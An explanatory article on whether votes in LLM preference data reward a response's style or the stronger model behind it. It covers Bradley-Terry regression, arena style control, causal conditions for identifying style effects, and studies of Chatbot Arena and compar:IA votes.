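# Is the style preferred, or the stronger model that uses it? Capability as a confounder in preference data

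## What a preference vote records

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rank their models and train new ones using people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. *Preference data* are the records of such choices, whether a person or another language model made them. They are hard to interpret because stronger models also tend to write in a recognisable style, with long answers, headings and bold text, so a preference for what those models get right can look like a preference for their style.

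A user asks how long savings take to double at 5% annual compound interest. A strong model gives the correct answer, about 14.2 years, under a heading and with the number in bold. A weak model gives 20 years, the answer for simple interest, in a line of plain prose. The user picks the first response. She may have checked the number, or she may have liked the layout and never looked at the number, or the layout may have made her trust a number she would otherwise have doubted. The record is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from it which difference decided the vote.

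*Style* is how a response is presented, including its length, formatting, tone and wording, as distinct from whether it is correct and does what the user asked. *Response quality* is how correct and useful a single response is. *Capability* is a model's ability to produce correct and useful content. A more capable model is more likely to give a good response, but it sometimes gets an interest calculation wrong, and a weaker model sometimes gets it right. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction, counting writing style as part of a model's "personality" and coding skill as a capability.

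### Where the votes come from

Much of the public data comes from *arenas*, sites where users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes voting on the best-known one, now called Arena. The user types any prompt, and the site shows the two models' answers side by side. The user can keep chatting before voting for the better model, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over grades because they saw no easy way to get so many different users to apply the same grading rubric. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models were anonymous count towards the ranking. This prevents brand names from influencing those votes, but users still see the style of each answer.

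Other arenas have different voters. The French government runs one for a mostly French-speaking public, and it had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The voters on the arena described in *MedArena* (2026) are clinicians.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) propose a simple model of the voter's decision in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The voter presses "both are bad" if neither answer's perceived quality reaches her threshold, and otherwise prefers the answer she perceives as better. Perceived quality depends partly on how closely she scrutinises the answer, so a voter who skims can mistake a tidy wrong answer for a good one. Termignon and colleagues have the same worry about their own site, where some users may skip parts of the responses or judge them by length, tone and formatting.

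A win also shows only that a voter preferred one answer to the other, and is poor evidence that the answer was good. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters became harder to please but continued to rank the models in the same way.

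What a vote records also depends on which models wrote the responses. In an arena, the two responses in a typical pair differ in style and come from models that differ in capability. A developer can instead sample one model twice on the same prompt. Capability is then equal, but quality may still differ, because the same model can get the interest sum right once and wrong once. Some developers deliberately pair strong responses with weak ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model of that name, describes doing this to create a clear contrast for training. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used pairs in which the preferred response came from Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and the other from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In data like these, anything the stronger model habitually does differently, including layout, appears in the preferred responses.

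Human votes cost money, so developers also use *automated judges*, which are language models prompted to compare or grade responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls this a scalable way to approximate human preferences. Automated judges' choices also relate to style much as human choices do. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 pairs that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all judged. They measured how closely each group's choices were associated with a trait on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no useful association. For greater verbosity, the values were 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert choices, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Everyone judged the same responses, so the gap between the experts and GPT-4 Turbo must come from the judges. The association they share is harder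 to explain, because the longer responses may have been better.

### From votes to scores

To turn votes into a ranking, arenas use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model one score and predicts each contest from the difference between two scores. With scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning the vote. A lead of 0.5 raises that chance to about 62%, a lead of 1 to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The analyst chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

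The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A 73% chance of winning is odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 2.7 is roughly $e^1$: the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in scores. The Bradley-Terry model is thus a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and an analyst can add further terms to it, such as the difference in length between the two responses. (Arenas do this under the name of *style control*.)

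Researchers often report such a term as a change in odds per standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. If the standard deviation of the difference in length is 150 words, the reported figure compares a pair of equally long responses with a pair in which one is 150 words longer. Suppose the figure is 11% higher odds of winning for the longer response. In an otherwise even match, its odds go from 1 to 1.11, and its chance of winning goes from 50% to 1.11/2.11, or about 52.6%. That is 26 extra wins in a thousand contests, fewer than "11%" might suggest. If the response already had an 80% chance, its odds go from 4 to 4.44 and its chance to 81.6%.

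Developers use the same equation to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. They then use the scores to train or select other models. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that each score belongs to a prompt and response together, whereas an arena's score belongs to a language model. Training on preference data adjusts the reward model until winning responses tend to score higher than losing ones. The scores are based only on the text, so if headings help to predict the winner, for whatever reason, responses with headings will tend to score higher.

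### Capability as a confounder

A *confounder* causes both the feature under study and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. Capability can be a confounder when the developers of the stronger models have also trained them to write in a certain style.

In a hypothetical comparison, a strong model is right 80% of the time and uses headings in 90% of its responses, while a weak model is right 50% of the time and uses headings in 10%. Within each model, responses with headings are right as often as those without. Voters pick the correct response, and toss a coin if both are right or both are wrong. The strong model then wins 65% of contests. In 82 of every 100 pairs, exactly one response has headings, and in 81 of those 82 it is the strong model's. Across these 82 pairs, the response with headings wins about 65% of the time, even though voters ignore headings.

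Voters who ignored correctness and picked headings 65% of the time would produce the same figure. The two groups' votes would differ only in the remaining 19 pairs, where both responses have headings, neither does, or only the weak model's does. If every response from the strong model had headings and none from the weak model did, those pairs would not exist and the votes could not distinguish between the explanations. Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap*.

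Real arena votes show the same mixture. In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues found that winning correlated with more structured formatting (0.17 on their scale), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). The lower value for correctness is not good evidence that voters care less about truth than about layout. The scale multiplies agreement by the share of pairs in which one response has more of the trait, so correctness gets a low value when the two responses are often equally correct. A language model also did the labelling, and it can surely recognise a longer answer more reliably than a truer one. Findeis and colleagues warn that these are correlations.

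Some features cannot be classified as either style or quality, even in principle. Suppose the strong model had added a derivation to its answer about the savings: the balance grows by a factor of 1.05 each year, so it doubles when $1.05^t = 2$, which gives $t = \ln 2 / \ln 1.05 \approx 14.2$. This makes the response longer, but also better, because the user can check the result and redo the calculation for 6%. A word count cannot distinguish this response from one padded with a paragraph on the virtues of saving. Treating all length as style would therefore misclassify the derivation, while treating it all as quality would give credit for the padding. The derivation is a *mediator*, one of the ways in which a model's capability leads people to vote for it, so adjusting for its length removes some of what the analyst wanted to measure.

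### What a wrong attribution costs

A developer who interprets a preference for better answers as a preference for headings will train the model to use headings. Preference training is good at teaching stylistic habits like this. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, without a separate reward model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on pairs in which the preferred response had more bold sections than the rejected one. The model then wrote more bold sections, even though the preferred responses had fewer than it had been writing before training. There was no increase when the two responses had equal numbers of bold sections or when the preference was reversed.

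Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, point out that preference training picks up any systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not it relates to content. They were trying to teach a model new facts, using a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer agreed with the reference on the facts, so the two differed mainly in style. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of those correct answers along with the wrong ones and did not improve accuracy.

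Training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one can make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet training on more of these broad, general-purpose outputs brought no gain on a benchmark of factual questions. Accuracy did rise considerably when the models were trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the benchmark. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explain a machine learning technique with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitator's is wrong throughout. The experiment used models that are now old and trained them on ChatGPT's text rather than on preference votes,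 so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it for preference training.

The opposite mistake is to attribute votes to capability when they were due to style, so that an appealing style hides a weaker model. The usual example is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, gave an arena score for an "experimental chat version" that was not the model people could download. The arena's operators later described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted. When Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions on the same prompts, the arena version was almost always more verbose and enthusiastic, and it used more bold and italic text. The arena version had ranked second, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that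 the public version entered at 32nd.

The thirty-place gap in rank exaggerates the difference between the two versions, since The Decoder notes that the gaps between models' scores were often marginal. The public version was also strong, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two versions were different models, so their answers may have differed in content as well as style. With style control, the arena version fell only from second place to fifth. The remaining distance to 32nd could reflect style that the adjustment missed or a real difference in the answers.

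## When a style effect can be recovered from preference data

A *causal graph* is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. For an arena vote, arrows run from a model's capability to response quality and style, and from quality and style to the vote. The prompt affects quality, style and the vote. Capability affects quality more on a hard question than on an easy one, a request for a recipe calls for a list, and a user who wants a poem judges responses by different criteria than one who wants a tax rule explained.

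The effect of style is how much the vote would change if the style changed and the content did not. For example, the correct answer about the savings, with its heading and its number in bold, might get 70% of the votes against a rival answer. If the same voters give it 66% when only the heading and bold are removed, the formatting added four percentage points to its share on that pair.

No one can cast a first vote on the same pair twice, so researchers have to estimate one of the two shares from other people or other pairs. Some run experiments with content-preserving rewrites, which change a response's style but not its claims. Researchers who have only existing preference data must look for pairs that come close to such an experiment. The obstacle is confounding by capability, shown in the diagram as the indirect path from style back to capability and then through quality to the vote.

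### Why the model's name is not enough

Suppose that voters ignore bold text and that a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time, however the answers are formatted. The strong model uses bold in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, and neither model's bold answers are better than its plain ones.

| Which answer has bold text | Share of all pairs | How often the bold answer wins |
|---|---|---|
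| Only the strong model's | 64% | 70% |
| Only the weak model's | 4% | 30% |
| Both or neither | 32% | – |

Exactly one answer has bold text in 68% of all pairs. The bold answer wins in 0.64 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 46% of all pairs, so it wins 46/68, or 67.6%, of the pairs where only one answer has bold text. An analyst who didn't know which model wrote which answer might conclude that bold text doubles the odds of winning.

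The effect disappears once she splits the pairs by which model used bold. Bold wins 70% of the time when the strong model used it and 30% when the weak model did, so the strong model wins 70% of the time either way. She can make the same comparison with a Bradley-Terry regression that includes a term for bold text. Let $d$ be the strong model's score (its *model coefficient*) minus the weak model's. Let $b$ be the *style coefficient*, the change in the log-odds of winning that goes with being the only answer with bold text. The log-odds that the strong model wins are $d + b$ when only its answer has bold and $d - b$ when only the weak model's does. Both equal $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, so $d$ is about 0.85 and $b$ is zero.

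Splitting by model worked because bold was unrelated to quality within either model. But when one model wrote both answers in a pair, it might have bolded its result after working through the sum and written plain prose when guessing, so that its bold answers are correct 80% of the time and its plain ones 60%. Voters still ignore bold. They pick the correct answer, and choose at random if both are right or both are wrong.

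When one answer is bold and the other plain, only the bold one is correct in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs, and only the plain one in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. In the remaining 56%, both answers are right or both are wrong, and bold wins half of those. Bold therefore wins 60% of all pairs even though style has no effect. Capability is the same on both sides, so a regression would attribute the whole preference to bold text, with a style coefficient of about 0.41. To see that style has no effect, the analyst has to check which answers are correct and look at the pairs where both are right or both are wrong, of which bold wins 50%.

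### What has to be true of the data

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which recorded votes reveal how people would vote on other pairs. It treats a prompt and its two responses like a drug in a clinical trial, and the vote like the patient's recovery. Each person has a potential vote on every possible pair, but the data contain only the votes on pairs that person saw.

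Their *consistency* condition requires a person's recorded vote to equal her potential vote on the pair she saw. A user who judged each answer against the ten she had read before it could violate this condition, because her vote would depend on more than that pair.

*Unconfoundedness* means that people's potential votes are independent of which texts they received. This condition does not rule out confounding by capability because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress, it concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. The condition is doubtful for Arena, where users write their own prompts. Both answers in a pair still go to the same user, so this problem alone can't make bold text win among users who are indifferent to it, but it does make the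 result harder to generalise. If programmers receive most of the formatted answers and also like formatting, their votes are poor evidence about people who ask for poems.

A clinical trial also needs some patients on each treatment. The literal equivalent for text would be collecting votes on every possible pair of responses, which is impractical. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore work with features of the texts, such as the type of task, factual correctness, style and length. *Latent sufficiency* is the condition that some list of features captures everything in the texts that affects how people rate them. In the one-model example, an analyst who records only bold text violates this condition, because correctness also affects the vote. *Latent positivity* is overlap applied to the prompt and both responses together, so every combination of their features must have some chance of occurring.

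If all four conditions hold, then

$$E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L \mid z_x, z, z'].$$

Here $L$ is 1 if the response $y$ beats $y'$ on the prompt $x$ and 0 if it loses. The features of the prompt are $z_x$, and those of the two responses are $z$ and $z'$. The left side is the share of people who would prefer $y$, even if nobody has seen the pair. The right side is the share of recorded votes for the corresponding response in pairs with the same features.

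Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measure the effect of a single feature with the *average marginal component effect*, which they adapt from survey research. For bold text, it is the chance that a bold response beats a plain one when the two match on every other feature, averaged over some mix of those other features. A value of 50% means no effect.

The analyst chooses the mix of tasks, and that choice can change the measured style preference. In another of their examples, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. Data that are mostly summaries would then show a preference for shorter responses, and data that are mostly stories might show the opposite. Because the two responses in a pair share a prompt, anything about the prompt that raises both ratings equally cancels out, but differences in how much length people want from each kind of task remain.

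### When only strong models use a style

Suppose the strong model in the first example always used bold text and the weak one never did. Latent positivity fails, because the strong model's kind of content never appears without bold. Of the two equations for $d$ and $b$, only $d + b = 0.85$ remains. A model gap of 0.85 with no bold effect fits the votes perfectly, as does a gap of 0 with a bold effect of 0.85, or a gap of 2 with a bold effect of −1.15. More votes would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help divide it between the model gap and the bold effect.

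Checking whether the answers are correct can help separate a preference for style from a preference for capability. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and always uses headings, while a weak one is right 50% of the time and never uses them. In half of all pairs, both are right or both are wrong. Voters who care only about correctness will split those pairs evenly, while voters who go by headings will still favour the strong model. The analyst can therefore tell the two groups apart, which she couldn't do from the models' names because each model always uses the same style.

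This works only to the extent that quality depends on correctness alone. If the strong model's correct answers are also better explained, headings and good explanations still always occur together, and checking the final number will not separate them. Some combinations are rare whichever model is writing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of responses that are both complete and succinct, since completeness usually takes some elaboration.

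Strong correlations cause problems well before overlap disappears. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses are scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated voters who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They used these simulated choices to build training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly a lead in truthfulness correlated with a lead in instruction-following. They then trained reward models on the texts and choices, without the scores. They tested the models on new pairs like those in training, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

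| Correlation in the training pairs | Accuracy on similar new pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Even without any correlation in training, the conflicting pairs were harder, with a gap of 4.8 points, presumably because the two qualities partly cancel and leave a narrower margin. A correlation of 0.9 roughly doubled the gap, to 9.8 points. Accuracy on similar pairs barely changed, so a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would have seen little wrong. A high correlation is not unusual, and it was 0.63 across the whole of UltraFeedback.

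The reason is that a pair is informative about the relative weight of two qualities only when they point in opposite directions. If one response is better on both, it wins whatever the weights are. For score differences that follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The two attributes favor different responses in half of all pairs when their correlation is zero, in about 30% at 0.6 and in 14% at 0.9. The same arithmetic applies to layout and correctness. The useful pairs contain a well-formatted wrong answer and a plain right one, and they become scarce as strong models converge on one way of writing. The experiment did not involve style, and its voters followed a formula. It never removed overlap completely, so a large enough dataset would in principle have solved the problem.

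To test a complete lack of overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which people had judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and provocative ones for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic judgements for the missing combinations, such as provocative requests judged for helpfulness, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the standard of judgement matched the type of request. They compared an ordinary reward model with one whose training discouraged it from keeping information about the type of request. When the standard matched the request in 90% of the training data, the modified model was right on 58.9% of mismatched test cases and the ordinary one on 55.9%. When it always matched, the figures were 53.5% and 54.9%, so the modified model did better only when the training data included some mismatched cases.

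Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments may support the same conclusions under weaker conditions. For style, a second environment would be useful if weak models there had adopted the strong models' formatting.

### Changing one feature of a text changes others

Randomisation alone does not isolate the effect of a style, as political scientists who experiment with speeches and advertisements have found. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use the term *latent treatment* for a feature that a researcher can change only by changing the text. The negativity of a campaign advertisement is one example, and the formatting of an answer is another. Assigning advertisements at random makes the people who see negative ones similar to the people who see the others, but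 the advertisements may still differ in much more than negativity.

In their invented example, negative advertisements reduce turnout by 8 percentage points on average. Whether an advertisement focuses on policy also affects turnout, and the share that do is different among negative advertisements than among the others. Turnout is 36.0% among people who saw a negative advertisement and 46.7% among the rest. That 10.7-point difference is well above the true effect, even though people were assigned to advertisements at random.

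The simple comparison would be correct if the unmeasured features were unrelated to the measured one or had no effect on the outcome. Neither condition is plausible for formatting in arena votes if the analyst has not measured correctness.

Measuring a feature coarsely can also mislead. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, imagine two biographies of a political candidate that both mention military service, but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. An analyst who records only whether a biography mentions service would treat the two as equivalent. Recording only whether an AI response contains a table has the same weakness, because the numbers in the table may be wrong.

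To measure the effect of a feature, political scientists usually write two texts that differ only in that feature. Of 29 survey experiments that Fong and Grimmer found in two leading journals, 66% used texts in which some other feature might also have changed, and 97% used only one text for each condition. Even if nothing else changes, an experiment with one text per condition measures the feature's effect only in that text. Removing the bold from an answer about savings might lower its score by four points, while removing it from a long list of drug interactions might lower the score far more.

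Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each text. In December 2019, they showed Americans arguments that did or did not mention an American commitment to Hong Kong, then asked whether the United States should help protesters there. They worded the commitment in 100 ways. Mentioning it raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in October 2020. A critic could object that the texts about the commitment also contained more dates, which might make the issue seem more important. With a single text per condition, Fong and Grimmer would have had to run a new experiment to address this objection. Because the wording varied, they could instead count the dates and adjust for them, and the estimates fell only to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

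Arena data share this advantage, since they contain a great many different answers with bold text and without it. Fong and Grimmer also point out that every confounder of this kind is in the text itself, so a researcher who can think of one can measure it. (For correctness that is a little optimistic: the claims are in the text, but the facts needed to check them often aren't.)

Each further adjustment, however, makes comparable answers harder to find. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between fidelity, meaning how fully the analyst's measurements capture the rest of the text, and overlap, meaning whether comparable texts exist with and without the feature. An analyst who compares only equally correct answers leaves many other differences unadjusted. One who also requires the same examples, the same caveats and the same order of points may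 find no pairs left. Fong and Grimmer observe that adjusting for the entire text is impossible, because no text both has a feature and lacks it. Researchers are still looking for better ways to handle this problem, and *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) proposes using large language models.

An analyst who chooses the style features after looking at the votes can also mistake noise for an effect. She could define "structured" by headings, bullet points, short paragraphs or some mixture, and one of these will probably predict the winners by luck. The journal version of *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami et al., 2022) recommends splitting the data at random, then using one part to settle the definitions and the other, only once, to estimate the effect. This guards against chance findings, but if strong models wrote most of the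 structured answers, the confounding remains because it is present in both parts.

### Style that makes an answer better

So far, style and quality have been separate causes of the vote. Sometimes style also affects quality, because a clear layout can make an answer more useful. Instructions for repairing a washing machine are easier to follow as numbered steps than as the same words in one long paragraph. Clear structure is a mediator here, like the derivation in the savings answer.

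Suppose two models are equally accurate, and the stronger one's only advantage is that it explains things in clear steps more often, in 80% of its answers compared with 20% of the weaker model's. When only one answer has steps, users choose it 70% of the time. Otherwise, they choose at random. The stronger model then wins 62% of all comparisons. A regression with a term for steps would give a style coefficient of 0.85 and no remaining gap between the models.

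Adjusting for layout removes a real advantage of the stronger model if users chose the numbered steps because they could follow them to fix the machine, but only a cosmetic one if users merely liked how the list looked. The votes and coefficients are the same in both cases. Overlap doesn't resolve this, because the data already contain every combination of model and layout. The analyst needs to find out why users preferred the steps, for instance by checking whether the repairs succeeded.

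Whether to adjust therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much a model helps people should not adjust for helpful structure. Someone who wants to know how layout affects votes should compare answers with the same content, but should not adjust for how easy users found them to follow, because layout affects votes partly by making answers easier to read. Similarly, Fong and Grimmer count an advertisement's negative tone as part of the treatment rather than a confounder, because the tone is a consequence of making the advertisement negative.

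Some recent methods for training reward models assume that style has no effect on the true reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on attributes such as factuality and relevance, and classes length and formatting as "spurious". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes the same assumption about length and stylistic bias. The assumption is reasonable for its example, a mathematical answer that gets longer while the quality of the solution stays the same, but less reasonable for the savings derivation, which is more than padding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead include style and length among the features that may affect what people want.

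## Regression studies of arena votes

Arenas already fit a Bradley-Terry regression to their votes, so the easiest way to look for a style preference in existing data is to add measures of style to that regression. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang introduced this method, called style control, in *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 blog post from LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena. They wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high on the site and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested.

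### How style control works

Style control adds four terms to the ordinary ranking regression, for differences between the two answers: their length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The log-odds that model A's answer wins become

$$s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the model coefficients, each $z$ is a difference in one style feature, and each $\gamma$ is the style coefficient for that feature. LMSYS measures the differences in proportion to the total. If the two answers have $f_A$ and $f_B$ of some feature, then

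$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B},$$

which the analyst then standardises, so that one unit is one standard deviation. The division makes a difference of 20 tokens count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) and for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). It has an odder effect on formatting. When one answer has no headers, the formula gives 1 whether the other has one header or twelve.

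The results depend on which features are in the regression together.

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56% chance in an otherwise even match. With length included, the three formatting features each add only 2% to 3% to the odds. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists more than triples, while those for bold and headers almost triple and almost double, respectively. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so without length in the regression, the formatting terms capture part of the association between length and winning. The length coefficient barely changes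 when formatting is left out, and LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor.

But correctness is missing from all three rows, so the measured effect of length could reflect correctness, just as the effect of lists reflected length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this, giving the example that working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

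With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. The adjusted ranking was optional at first. It has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*.

### Two answers from one regression

A single regression estimates both model scores, adjusted for style, and style coefficients, adjusted for the model. Leaderboards need the scores, but the style coefficients matter more for judging whether capability is a confounder.

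To see how the adjustment works, split the amount of bold text in an answer into its model's usual amount, $m$, and the answer's departure from that amount, $e$. If the regression uses the plain difference in bold text, the log-odds are

$$s_A - s_B + \gamma(f_A - f_B) = (s_A + \gamma m_A) - (s_B + \gamma m_B) + \gamma(e_A - e_B).$$

The two brackets are constants, one for each model. Whatever value $\gamma$ takes, the regression can fit them by shifting the model scores, so the votes determine $\gamma$ only through the departures in the last term. (With LMSYS's relative differences the split is only approximate, though the logic is the same.)

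If the regression leaves out the model scores, $\gamma$ also reflects any tendency of better models to use more bold text. Fitting the regression with and without the scores therefore shows how much of a style association comes from differences between models.

### The French votes with and without model terms

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, made this comparison with votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. They began with 137,293 French-language conversations in which the user had picked a winner. In 11% of these, the user kept chatting after voting, so the researchers cut each conversation off at the vote and measured only the text the voter could have seen.

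The full regression has thirteen style features. Five are kinds of formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji), one is length, and the other seven describe the language, including readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. Vocabulary variety is the proportion of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens. The proportion over a whole answer would fall as the answer got longer, because long texts reuse common words. The regression covers the 127,092 votes, on 116 models, for which all thirteen measurements exist.

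| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds without model terms | Change in odds with model terms | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% | 59% |
| Vocabulary variety | +32.3% | +16.8% | 45% |
| Average sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% | 89% |

Sentence length is the clearest case. French users preferred models that happen to write long sentences, and an analyst who ignored the models' identities would mistake this for a preference for long sentences. A given model wins about as often when its sentences are long as when they are short, and the remaining 2.3% difference is not statistically significant.

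Much of the association with bold text disappears for the same reason. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's rating and its average use of bold, lists and headers, which makes capability a possible confounder. If anything, the reduction is larger than the table shows, because adding strong predictors to a logistic regression tends to push the other coefficients away from zero.

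The drop in the bold coefficient may not be due to capability alone. The model terms absorb anything constant about a model that affects its chances of winning, which could include a friendly tone or a habit of refusing requests as well as accuracy. If users liked friendly models and friendly models used more bold text, adding the model terms would also lower the bold coefficient. The comparison shows that more than half of the raw association with bold text comes from differences between models, but not which differences.

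### Why the remainder is not a causal effect

The remaining 11% comes from variation among answers from the same model, and those answers also differ in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues list correctness, prompt difficulty and refusals among the factors that model terms cannot remove.

A model, for example, usually declines a request in a sentence or two of plain text. If voters dislike refusals, its longer answers with more bold text will win more often, even if no voter cares about formatting.

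A single score per model also ignores that models are better at some things than others. A model might be unusually good at health questions and also use more bold text when answering them. To check for this, Zilinskas and colleagues ran a separate regression, with its own model scores, for each of fourteen subject areas. The bold coefficient was positive in all of them, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government. It was also positive for eight of nine types of task. The exception was translation, where emphasis has little use and the estimate of −11.8% was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They sorted the tasks using unvalidated keyword rules, and a third of the prompts fitted no category. Still, the association is too widespread for one subject or one kind of request to explain it.

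None of these checks includes a measure of correctness, and there is some reason to expect that adding one would lower the bold coefficient further. The bold estimate shrank each time Zilinskas and colleagues added something that tends to accompany bold text. With model terms but no other style features, it was +27.0%. With the other four kinds of formatting added, it was +19.0%, or +20.4% on the slightly smaller set of votes used for the full regression. With length and language added as well, it was +11.0%. The estimate for headers fell even faster, from +22.3% alone to +9.1% alongside the other formatting and +6.8% in the full regression. The estimate for lists in the full regression was +1.7%, which is not significant.

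The coefficient for vocabulary variety is more stable. It stayed between +11.7% and +16.8% when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the formula, removed common function words or excluded capitalised words, a rough way to remove proper names. However, vocabulary variety may not count as style. An answer that gives three concrete examples will use more different words than one that makes the same point three times. People who care only about content would prefer the first answer, which would produce a positive coefficient. Technical terms also raise the measure, so Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling it "richness".

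Length had a coefficient of +8.3% in the full regression, but the association was much stronger among shorter answers. For these, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This could be because length partly measures completeness, since a two-sentence answer may leave out something the user needed, whereas a page-long answer probably doesn't. It could also be because users like answers to look substantial and stop caring about length once they do.

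The style features add little to predictions of individual votes. A regression with model scores and formatting correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and adding length and all the language features raised this to 64.2%. The intervals around the coefficients may also be too narrow, because the data do not identify users. If a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes, there are fewer independent judgements than votes.

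### Short and long conversations

About 11% of the compar:IA votes came after two or more exchanges, and formatting had a much weaker association with winning in those conversations. The figures below are from the regression with all thirteen features and the model terms.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds after one exchange | Change in odds after several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
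| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

The differences are statistically significant for bold text and headers, but not for length or vocabulary variety. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that voters may rely heavily on formatting as a cue when they have seen only one answer from each model. After several exchanges, voters have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. Research on teaching materials shows that headings and emphasis direct readers' attention and help them learn, but not that such cues lose their value as people learn more. Zilinskas and colleagues say that this last step is their own inference.

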